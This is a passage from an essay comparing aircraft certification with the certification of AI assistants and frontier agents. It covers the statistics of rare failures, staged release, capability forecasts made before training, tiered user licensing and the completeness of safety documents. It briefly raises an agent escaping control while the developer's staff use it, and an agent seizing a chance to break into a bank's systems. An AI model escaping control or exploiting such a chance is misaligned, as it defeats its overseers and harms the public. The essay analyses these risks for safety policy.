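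However, a narrow task can still be hard to certify. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), a paper on neural networks that help aircraft avoid collisions, cites a review that found no single method sufficient at every level of risk. Mathematical proof, monitoring during flight and limits built into the design each cover only some of the requirements. A classifier whose mistakes can bring down an airplane therefore needs several kinds of evidence.

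#### The assistant

If people had 500 million conversations a day with an AI assistant and one in 100 million led to serious harm, there would be five cases of serious harm a day, from a failure too rare for ordinary tests to find. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below one in 100 million, the developer would need about 300 million conversations without serious harm, by the same formula used to calculate how many failure-free flight hours are needed.

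A developer could collect 300 million conversations through a gradual release. If it first gave the new version to 1 percent of users, it would collect five million conversations a day and reach that total in 60 days. This resembles the flight-test period for an amateur-built aircraft, except that the aircraft's builder mostly risks their own life, while the AI trial would put members of the public at risk. At a rate of one serious case per 100 million conversations, they would suffer three during the trial on average.

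An AI assistant is easier to fix than an aircraft when its developer runs the model on its own servers, because the developer can replace a faulty model for every user at once. The Zodiac's makers, by contrast, had to persuade each owner of a kit-built Zodiac airplane to modify the wing.

#### The frontier agent

The FAA plans to learn about AI from low-risk cases first, starting with experimental aircraft and small drones. Low-risk uses of a frontier agent are less informative, because an agent's record of booking a million trips without trouble reveals little about what it would do if it had a chance to break into a bank's computer systems.

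*Certified Safe* requires predictions before training, and these come closest to flight testing in small steps. The developer estimates what the model will be able to do at each checkpoint, adds safeguards suited to a somewhat more capable model, and may have to pause if the model exceeds the estimate. This would work well if abilities grew smoothly, but as *Certified Safe* warns, some have appeared suddenly, and a model might pass from harmless to dangerous between two checkpoints.

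Licensing users would reduce some of the risk from AI. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that company frameworks and compute thresholds specify what developers must do but barely cover who may obtain a capability. It proposes using the same thresholds and tests to sort users into tiers. This could keep a powerful hacking tool from most criminals, but it would not protect against an agent that escapes control while the developer's own staff are using it.

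*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) concludes that aviation's requirements for structure and evidence cannot transfer to AI systems as a whole, but can apply to the documents that govern them, because a document stays fixed once written. An auditor could check whether a safety framework names a responsible person and a test for every risk. Nobody has yet shown that companies with more complete documents have fewer failures.

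Amodei expects the airplane comparison to stop fitting at some point, perhaps soon. He writes that the most powerful systems may then look "more like weaponizable nuclear materials" and need stricter rules than he currently proposes. A light-sport manufacturer gets lighter checks in return for selling a limited aircraft, but the developer of such an AI system could offer an equally limited version only by removing the abilities that make it valuable.
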